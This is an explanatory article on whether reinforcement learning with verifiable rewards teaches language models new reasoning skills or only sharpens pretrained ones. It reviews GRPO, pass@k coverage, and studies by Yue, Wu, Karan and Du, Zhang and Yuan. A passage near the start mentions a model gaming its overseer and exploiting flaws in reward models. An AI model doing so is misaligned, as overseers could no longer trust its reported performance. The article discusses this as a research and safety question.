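# Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only brings out pretrained ones

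## The question and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually go through more than one kind of training. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and code and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given text. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Given a mathematics problem, the base model may continue with a correct solution, a wrong one, or a list of further problems, depending on which tokens are drawn.

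Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For chatbots, the score long came mainly from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for this later stage of training, replaced this model with a program that checks whether an answer is right, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program may compare the last number in a solution with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests.

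The gains from reinforcement learning can be large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek created R1-Zero by training a base model with rewards from automatic checkers, without any worked examples to imitate. This training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Researchers disagree about what happened during training. The model may have learned to do mathematics that it could not do before, or it may already have been able to do most of it, unreliably, and training made the good solutions more frequent. DeepSeek's own papers differ on this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) attributed the gains from reinforcement learning to correct answers becoming more frequent, and doubted that "fundamental capabilities" had improved. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* started from the hypothesis that unrestricted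 reinforcement learning would encourage new reasoning capabilities.

The answer matters for safety because a model might game its overseer (the person, model or test whose judgement decides its reward or deployment) by acting to influence that judgement rather than to do the task as intended. Restricting reinforcement learning might keep this ability out of models if reinforcement learning creates it, but could at most change how often models use it if pretraining already supplies it.

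### What the training does

"Base model" in this debate usually means whichever model the reinforcement learning started from, which varies between experiments. R1-Zero started from a model with pretraining only. *Tulu 3* started from a model already tuned on example answers and human preferences. Other experiments start from a distilled model, which learned by imitating a stronger model's outputs. A distilled model may owe its skills to that stronger model rather than its own pretraining, so using it as the baseline gives a narrower test than comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning.

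Write π for the model in training, x for a question, y for an answer that the model samples, and r(x, y) for the checker's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which with a 0-or-1 checker is the share of answers that pass. The second is an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, normally the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over the trained model's own answers, so it grows when the trained model gives high probability to answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. R1-Zero used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty was no longer measured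 from the starting model. Some researchers omit the penalty.

A common algorithm for pursuing this objective is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One training step runs as follows, with R1-Zero's settings in brackets:

1. Take a batch of questions (32) and let the current model write a group of answers to each (16 per question).
2. Run the checker on every answer.
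3. From each answer's reward subtract the average reward of its group, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the advantage. A clip limits how much a single update can gain by changing a probability.

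If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is nearly 4. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias. Earlier algorithms used a separate model, about the same size as the one being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves much of the memory and computation.

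If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) names this as a limitation of the method, and it also occurs when all the answers are right. The all-wrong case matters for the dispute about new abilities because the algorithm has no success to reinforce on a problem that the model never solves during training. If each answer has a 2% chance of being right, about 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. If the chance is one in a million, about one group in 62,500 contains one.

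Checkable rewards also help researchers because everyone can see what training rewards. A learned reward model only approximates the judgement that developers want, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, warns that the model being trained can exploit flaws in this approximation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. But checkable rewards only work for tasks whose results can be checked, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and code.

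### Counting attempts

A model's average score cannot show whether training added an ability. If a base model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the same test will usually record a success, and the model will seem to have gained a new skill. Researchers therefore give the base and trained models many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. The number of attempts, k, is also called the sampling budget, and the share of problems that a model solves at least once within that budget is its coverage.

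For one problem that the model solves with probability p per independent attempt, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The measure became established in work on code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 hand-written Python problems, each with its own tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The paper includes three example problems on which Codex's single-attempt chances of success were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred attempts, Codex is practically certain to solve the second but has only about a 39% chance of solving the third.

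Nobody knows p exactly, and estimating it introduces an error that the formula does not forgive. The obvious method is to sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and insert c/n for p. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so an overestimate of p adds less to the result than an equally large underestimate takes away, and the figure comes out too low on average. Their unbiased estimator asks how many of the possible groups of k answers, drawn from the n, contain no correct one:

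pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and n must be at least k. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs. Three of them do not include the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. The biased method gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The gap widens when successes are rare. With one correct answer in 256 and k = 256, the estimator gives 1 and the biased method gives 0.63. A single set of n answers is also enough to compute the estimate for every k up to n.

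Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the measure from code to mathematics and visual reasoning, and much of the later argument uses their approach. They set n to the largest k on each curve, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. At that k, the estimator gives only a yes or no for each problem, depending on whether any answer passed. That point is therefore the noisiest on the curve, and the comparison of coverage depends on it.

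Results also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because varied answers help when only one of them has to be right. A comparison of coverage before and after training therefore has to report these settings along with k.

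### How a better model can have lower coverage

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.02 per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves eight of them with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 50 | 64% | 80% |
| 80 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
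| 256 | 99.4% | 80% |

With one attempt the trained model is better by a factor of 36. It has almost reached its ceiling after two attempts, though, because its remaining failures all sit in two problems that more attempts cannot help. The base model's curve keeps climbing and crosses over at the 80th attempt. (The formula has to go in problem by problem. Inserting the trained model's average of 0.72 would predict almost 98% after three attempts and miss the ceiling completely.)

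Anyone who wants a problem solved would choose the trained model, since 256 attempts are of little use without a way to pick out the right one. Whether the same table shows new abilities depends on how many attempts the models are allowed. With a budget of 256 attempts, the base model very probably solves all eight of the problems that the trained model solves, plus two that the trained model doesn't, so training has added none and lost two. With a budget of 10, the base model solves about two of the ten, and most of the trained model's eight look new. A claim that an ability is new is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the budget.

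Yue and colleagues found crossings of this shape in real models.

### Three meanings of "new"

Some of the disagreement comes from using "new" for three different things.

A new ability can mean that an answer had zero probability before training and has a positive probability afterwards. Hardly any answer meets this definition, because of how models compute probabilities. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Since e to any finite power is greater than zero, every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So as long as sampling can pick any token, the base model already gives some probability to every finite answer, including a correct proof of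 any theorem with a proof short enough to write down.

The category is only almost empty because of that proviso. Yue and colleagues, for instance, used a common sampling setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 95% of the total probability. Some answers then have zero probability, and training can make them possible. But this depends on the sampling program as much as the model, and a different setting would make those answers possible without training.

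Positive probability is a very weak property. A model that picked every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would still have a positive probability, 10^−500, of producing a given 100-token answer. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of samples, and they base their argument on budgets of 128 or 1,024 samples. If "the base model could already do it" meant only that the probability was positive, it would be true of every model and every task, and no experiment could disprove it.

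At the other end, "new" can mean that a model now does routinely what it used to do occasionally. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, reinforcement learning raised a distilled model's accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle the model solved all of them both before and after training. Sharpening means making outputs more probable when the base model already produces them within a realistic number of attempts. It can make a useless tool dependable, and it changes a model's disposition, meaning how often the model does something it is able to do in ordinary use.

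Most of the dispute is about a meaning between these, that training brings within realistic reach something that was out of reach before. To make this precise, Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the correct answers to a question and call the question accessible if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold. They need the sum because any particular long answer is improbable, even for a model that almost always succeeds. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 10^−46, but the model may still solve the problem nearly every time with differently worded answers. In practice, the number of answers sampled sets the threshold. If the total chance of success is 1/n, then n attempts will include at least one success about 63% of the time, and if it is much smaller they will probably include none.

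An ability is new in this middle sense if the trained model reliably solves problems, including unseen ones, that the base model does not solve within a stated, realistic budget. The training objective allows this. At its exact optimum, the probability of every right answer rises by the same factor relative to the wrong ones. That factor is e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%. R1-Zero's β is much smaller, so the penalty would hardly limit the increase.

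Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one, which makes it hard to learn from questions the model almost never solves. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which *DeepSeek-R1* equates to 1.6 passes through the data. With 16 answers sampled each time a question came up, that is about 26 answers per question over the whole run. If the model's chance of solving a question stayed at one in a thousand, it would have had about a 2.5% chance of producing even one correct answer to it during training. Reinforcement learning can still help a model solve such questions, but mostly indirectly, when what it learns from problems it sometimes solves carries over to problems it never solves.

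## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

On the sharpening view, RLVR makes a model do reliably what its base model already did some of the time. People who hold this view accept that the gains are large and useful, and dispute only where they come from. If they are right, the base model, given enough attempts, should solve whatever the trained model solves. The trained model's solutions should already be fairly probable under the base model. A better way of sampling answers from the base model should also give similar gains without further training. Researchers have found some evidence for all three predictions, but the evidence for the first is by far the strongest.

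### Crossing curves in mathematics, code and images

Yue and colleagues tested the first prediction on a wide range of models. For mathematics they used models that had only been pretrained, namely Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that another team had trained further with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. For code and for mathematics problems with pictures, the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, because reinforcement learning straight after pretraining is unstable on those tasks.

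Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same instructions, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer (about twice that for one pair of code models). They left worked examples out of the prompts, although researchers usually include them for base models. This put the base models at a disadvantage, and they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 questions, at 128 attempts per problem. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two other trained models known for strong AIME results, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME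 with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. Results on the code and picture problems followed the same pattern.

The averages could still hide problems that only the trained model solves, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model missed. On Minerva, training moved many problems close to a 100% success rate and left fewer at 10% or 20%, but it increased the number with no successes.

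A model given a thousand attempts may sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without showing any working, which left 18. Seven of these were hard for the base model. One was ambiguous, and the base model gave a sound solution to five of the other six. The trained model did so for four of six. Six problems are too few to settle much. The code results are better evidence, since a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

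### How probable the trained model's solutions were beforehand

The second prediction concerns the solutions themselves. A base model might solve the same problems as its trained version by different and clumsier routes, in which case training would have taught it better methods. Yue and colleagues therefore measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity. For an answer of T tokens to a problem x, this is

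PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Yue and colleagues took 16 solutions to each of two AIME problems from both the base model and the trained model, and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens higher probabilities. It is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and 1.25 if every token has a probability of 0.8. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of roughly the more probable half of the base model's own solutions, which suggests that the base model would often write solutions like them.

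This is thin support for the broad claim that all of a trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. It comes from only two problems and one pair of models. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a single decisive token can be very unlikely and barely change it. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 except for one with a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is about 1.26, compared with 1.25 if every token had a probability of 0.8. If the unlikely token begins the key step of the argument, the base model will hardly ever find this solution.

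### More training and other algorithms

A defender of reinforcement learning could object that these models had too little training, or the wrong kind. To test this, Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems, held out 821 others, and measured its performance on both sets during training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
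|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but coverage of the same problems fell by two points, so the model stopped solving some problems even though it was being rewarded for solving them. The tradeoff was worse on unseen problems, where single-attempt accuracy rose by about 3 points and coverage fell by more than 4.

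Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including GRPO, DAPO (a variant of GRPO that samples several times as many answers during training) and the older method PPO. After training, single-attempt accuracy on the unseen problems was between 23.8% and 28.1%. The base model reached 69.1% in 256 attempts, more than 40 points above the best of these scores. Yue and colleagues read this gap as room for improvement that existing algorithms fail to use.

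Their detailed figures are more favorable to reinforcement learning than their summary, in which base models consistently come out ahead at large k. Three of the six algorithms finished slightly above the base model's coverage on the unseen problems, with the best at 69.7%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six did, with 96.4% to 97.4% against the base model's 96.2%. These leads amount to one to six problems, so they are weak evidence of new abilities. But they show that coverage need not shrink early in training, and for GRPO the shrinkage on MATH500 appeared only later.

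Less varied answers explain part of the loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made coverage at 128 attempts much lower. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model acts over many turns and gets feedback from its environment, might change the result.

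### Gains and losses question by question

Wu and colleagues followed this up with more models and much larger sampling budgets, mostly between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per question. The 2026 revision of *The Invisible Leash* sorts every question into one of four groups: solved at least once by both models, by the trained model only (a gain), by the starting model only (a loss), or by neither.

The paper's main test case is ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, with measures to keep its answers varied. If lengthy training creates new abilities, this model should have them. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote the paper, so its verdict does not come from hostile outsiders.

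| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR 7B (pictures and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

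Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since testing the same model twice would also produce some on questions it hardly ever solves. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could explain the imbalance in the last three rows.

The ProRL comparison cannot show that the 2,388 shared successes came from pretraining, because its starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had already gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The AceReason and Skywork models also started from distilled models.

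In Wu and colleagues' tests, training greatly improved performance on several puzzle types without any gain in coverage. On the hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but ProRL's starting model could already solve 80% within 32 attempts, 90% within 256 and eventually all of them, which fits sharpening well. A set of dice problems is harder to classify. The starting model solved none of them within 4 attempts, 32% within 128, 54% within 2,048 and all within 8,192, while ProRL solved all of them within 32. This counts as sharpening if 8,192 attempts are allowed, but with only 128, the starting model failed to solve about two thirds of the dice problems.

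On other puzzles, the trained model fell behind the starting model within a realistic number of attempts. In a set of problems about computing powers of numbers, ProRL solved 62% with one attempt, compared with 47% for the starting model. ProRL reached 90% after 8 attempts and stayed there through 1,024, while the starting model had solved every problem by its 32nd attempt.

Wu and colleagues also followed a distilled model through 300 steps of DAPO training. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 on an olympiad set. By step 300, the gains had shrunk to 5 and the losses had grown to 61. On Minerva and the 2025 AIME, coverage rose above its starting level partway through training but ended below it.

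The training objective does not require such losses. Wu and colleagues prove that if training treated each question separately and multiplied the probability of every correct answer to it by the same factor, coverage could never fall at any number of attempts. Real training uses a small sample of answers and adjusts parameters that all questions share, and it can lose rare correct solutions. The phrase "only sharpens" is therefore slightly too favorable to the training in these experiments, which made many successes more reliable but eliminated others.

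Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they measured the perplexity of good solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, under both ProRL and its starting model. On questions that ProRL had lost, the solutions were less probable under ProRL in every comparison. For Claude's solutions to lost AIME 2024 questions, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On the few olympiad questions that ProRL had gained, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

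### Where coverage grew

The gains are few, but Wu and colleagues report some that persist at very large budgets. Of the 48 questions that ProRL's second version gained, 39 lay outside mathematics. The first version kept a lead on three kinds of puzzle through the largest budget tested:

- On arc_1d, where the model has to work out how a row of digits changes, ProRL solved 68% within 2,048 attempts and the starting model 57%.
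- On boxnet, a planning task, the figures were 49% and 35% even after 16,384 attempts.
- On colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% in a single attempt. The starting model solved almost none within 4 attempts, 41% within 1,024 and 90% within 4,096.

On graph colouring, the starting model's score was still rising steeply with more attempts, so a larger number of attempts might have closed the gap. On boxnet, it gained only about one point when its attempts doubled from 8,192 to 16,384, so there is less reason to expect it to catch up.

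Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that ProRL had been trained on puzzles from this collection and usually answered in the format the checker expected, whereas the starting model often did not. They corrected for this by rewriting the prompts and accepting answers in other formats, and the gains remained, though they may have missed some mismatches. The second is that the starting model could do each part of a puzzle with some success but rarely got all the parts right in one answer, and training made it do so reliably. If the second explanation is right, reinforcement learning added an ability, even though the starting model already had all its parts.

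Coverage also grew in a few smaller cases. A Qwen2.5 mathematics model that Wu and colleagues trained with DAPO solved a net one more problem on the 2024 AIME and two more on the 2025 AIME, out of 30 each. OLMo's 83 gains made up about a tenth of everything it solved after training, a far larger share than for any other model in the table, while the share for ProRL's second version was 2%. These cases refute the claim that reinforcement learning never brings new problems within reach, but sharpening still describes most of what it did in these experiments.

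### What a stronger teacher adds

Distillation can widen a small model's coverage, so the lack of similar gains from reinforcement learning can't be explained by small models having no room to learn more. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with two models trained from it, one by reinforcement learning and one by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts. The measure that shows coverage shrinking after reinforcement learning can therefore also show it growing.

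Wu and colleagues trained copies of the same starting model on the same set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, one by imitating written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and the other with DAPO. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning matched or raised the starting model's coverage on all six test sets, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, coverage was 63% for the starting model, 55% after DAPO and 67% after supervised fine-tuning. With a single attempt, however, DAPO scored higher on Minerva, at 41% compared with 36% for supervised fine-tuning.

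Distillation gives a model much more information than reinforcement learning does. A written solution shows every step, including ones the model would almost never take by itself, while a checker only marks the model's own output right or wrong. This is a good reason to expect distillation to widen coverage more.

However, the contrast does not show where the teacher's skill came from. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than its students, and it also went through reinforcement learning. The new solutions it passed on may come from its larger pretraining, its reinforcement learning, or both. If some come from reinforcement learning, then the distillation results that people cite for the sharpening view partly reflect what reinforcement learning achieved in DeepSeek-R1.

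### What changed inside a small model

All of this evidence comes from grading answers, whereas Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal workings of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each list into a small number of active features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a line break or a unit of measurement. Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations from before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

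Over 600 steps of GRPO, about ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest near the model's output. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic signs, formula delimiters, and breaks between paragraphs and steps. Those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem.

This suggested that the model had mainly learned to present its answers properly, and the scores supported this. The reward required the right answer inside a particular pair of tags or a box, and by that strict standard accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When Du and colleagues accepted a right answer in any form, accuracy went from 27.5% to 30.8%, well within the margin of error. They then added the strengthened features directly to the untrained model's activations as it wrote. This crude intervention raised strict accuracy to 19.2%, reproducing the full gain from training.

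Their study also includes a small test of newly solved problems. With another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong in a single attempt, always choosing the most probable token. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on the first sampled attempt and 60% of them within four, so the test does not cover problems that a base model almost never solves.

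Du and colleagues traced the apparent end of progress to a schedule that shrank the updates towards zero. When they resumed training for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy with any answer format accepted reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning, and it is certainly more than formatting. But the figures measure single-attempt accuracy, which sharpening would also raise, so they do not show that the model could now solve problems that were out of reach before.

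The same study also found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples added 9 points, while reinforcement learning added 25. A better prompt can apparently produce much of reinforcement learning's gain on easy problems, but much less of it on harder ones.

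### Similar gains without training

The third prediction is that if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's probabilities, it should be possible to write down a sharpened version of them and sample from that instead. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) takes this approach.

The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method uses only the base model's own probabilities, with no checker and no information about which answers are right.

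Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open with token A, which has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one continuation, or with token B, which has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three equally likely continuations. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With α = 2, sampling at the matching low temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so B is chosen 69% of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete answers instead, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A is chosen 57% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a likely early step can leave the model with no good way to go on.

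Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since that would mean adding up over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when only the relative probabilities of its members are available:

1. Let the model write the first block of an answer.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, and let the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
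3. Compare the two versions. If the new one is more probable, keep it. If it is less probable, keep it only sometimes, and more rarely the less probable it is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then write the next block and revise the longer text in the same way.

If the model proposes its rewrites by ordinary sampling, the chance of keeping a new version x′ in place of x is min(1, (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1)). With α = 4, a version half as probable as the old one is kept one time in eight. The method is slow because, with 16 blocks and ten revisions per block, the model generates more than 40 times as many tokens as the final answer contains. Later work, such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), reduces the computation by concentrating the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain.

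Karan and Du tested this on two Qwen2.5 models and on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft. On MATH500, their sampler came close to the accuracy of models trained with GRPO. It beat those models on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems from the Codex paper, which is less surprising because the GRPO training was in mathematics. It also kept the variety of the base model's answers, so coverage over many attempts was much higher than after reinforcement learning. If these results held generally, they would be the best argument for the sharpening view, because they would show that the base model's own probabilities are enough to identify good solutions.

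A test from October 2026 suggests that they do not. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the sampler on three newer base models and compared it with their own GRPO training. On MATH-500, the sampler raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the trained models were still about 10 points better. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain, partly because all methods were limited to 8,192 tokens and the sampler raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%. A longer limit might help, but it would have to help a great deal to match the trained models.

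To find what the sampler was missing, Zhang and colleagues then had a base model with 4 billion parameters write the answers, but substituted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

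These results only partly support the sharpening view. The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in answers nearly as good as the trained model's, so it had most of what it needed. But when Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening and used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy only reached 14.7%. The base model's confidence was a poor guide at the places that mattered most, and the better choices there had to come from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

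## The case that reinforcement learning builds new skills

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills from pretraining into complex ones that the base model would almost never show. They accept that training often only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that this is expected on most benchmarks, because the base model already solves most of the problems given enough attempts, so training gives it little incentive to learn a new skill. A better test needs problems that the base model keeps failing even though it has the basic skills for them.

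Public mathematics and coding problems rarely allow such a test. Outsiders seldom know what a model's pretraining data contained, so they cannot tell a new method from a remembered one, and solving a few very hard problems barely changes the average score on a large test set. Supporters of this view have therefore invented tasks. They make sure a model has the component skills, withhold examples that combine them, and check whether reinforcement learning produces the combinations.

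### Chains of functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 small functions that change a piece of text. One removes the vowels, for example, and another doubles every character. The functions had meaningless names such as func_2, so the model could not guess from a name what a function does. The starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Training had two stages:

1. The model worked out the results of single functions with their code in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts, and trained the model to imitate about 116,000 of these answers. This method, rejection fine-tuning, left the model able to apply most functions given only their names.
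2. The model then practised on pairs of nested functions, without any code, and reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct final text. The pairs came from one group of functions, and the tests combined functions from another group.

One problem is to evaluate func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). Removing the vowels gives "htk", doubling each character gives "hhttkk", and capitalising every second character gives "hHtTkK". After rejection fine-tuning alone, the model only capitalised every second letter of the original word and answered "hToEk". It solved this chain of three functions after reinforcement learning on pairs of functions.

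| Second stage of training | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely helped with chains of functions, so getting better at single functions was not enough. Training the model to imitate correct answers to pairs of functions was not enough either, even for new pairs. The model learned to handle chains only when it was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that required combining functions.

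Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to problems that chained three functions. Without this reinforcement learning, more than half the answers ignored part of the chain, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. With it, no answers ignored the chain, and the most common error was applying one of the functions incorrectly.

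Repeated sampling gave different results for short and long chains. With one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five functions, the lead grew from about 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Averaging results across a benchmark that mixed both kinds of problem could hide the growing lead on long chains.

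The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target, using each given number once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of the game by rejection fine-tuning, and it then solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single text functions raised this to about 20%, and training that also included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither model had any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had learned to combine text functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

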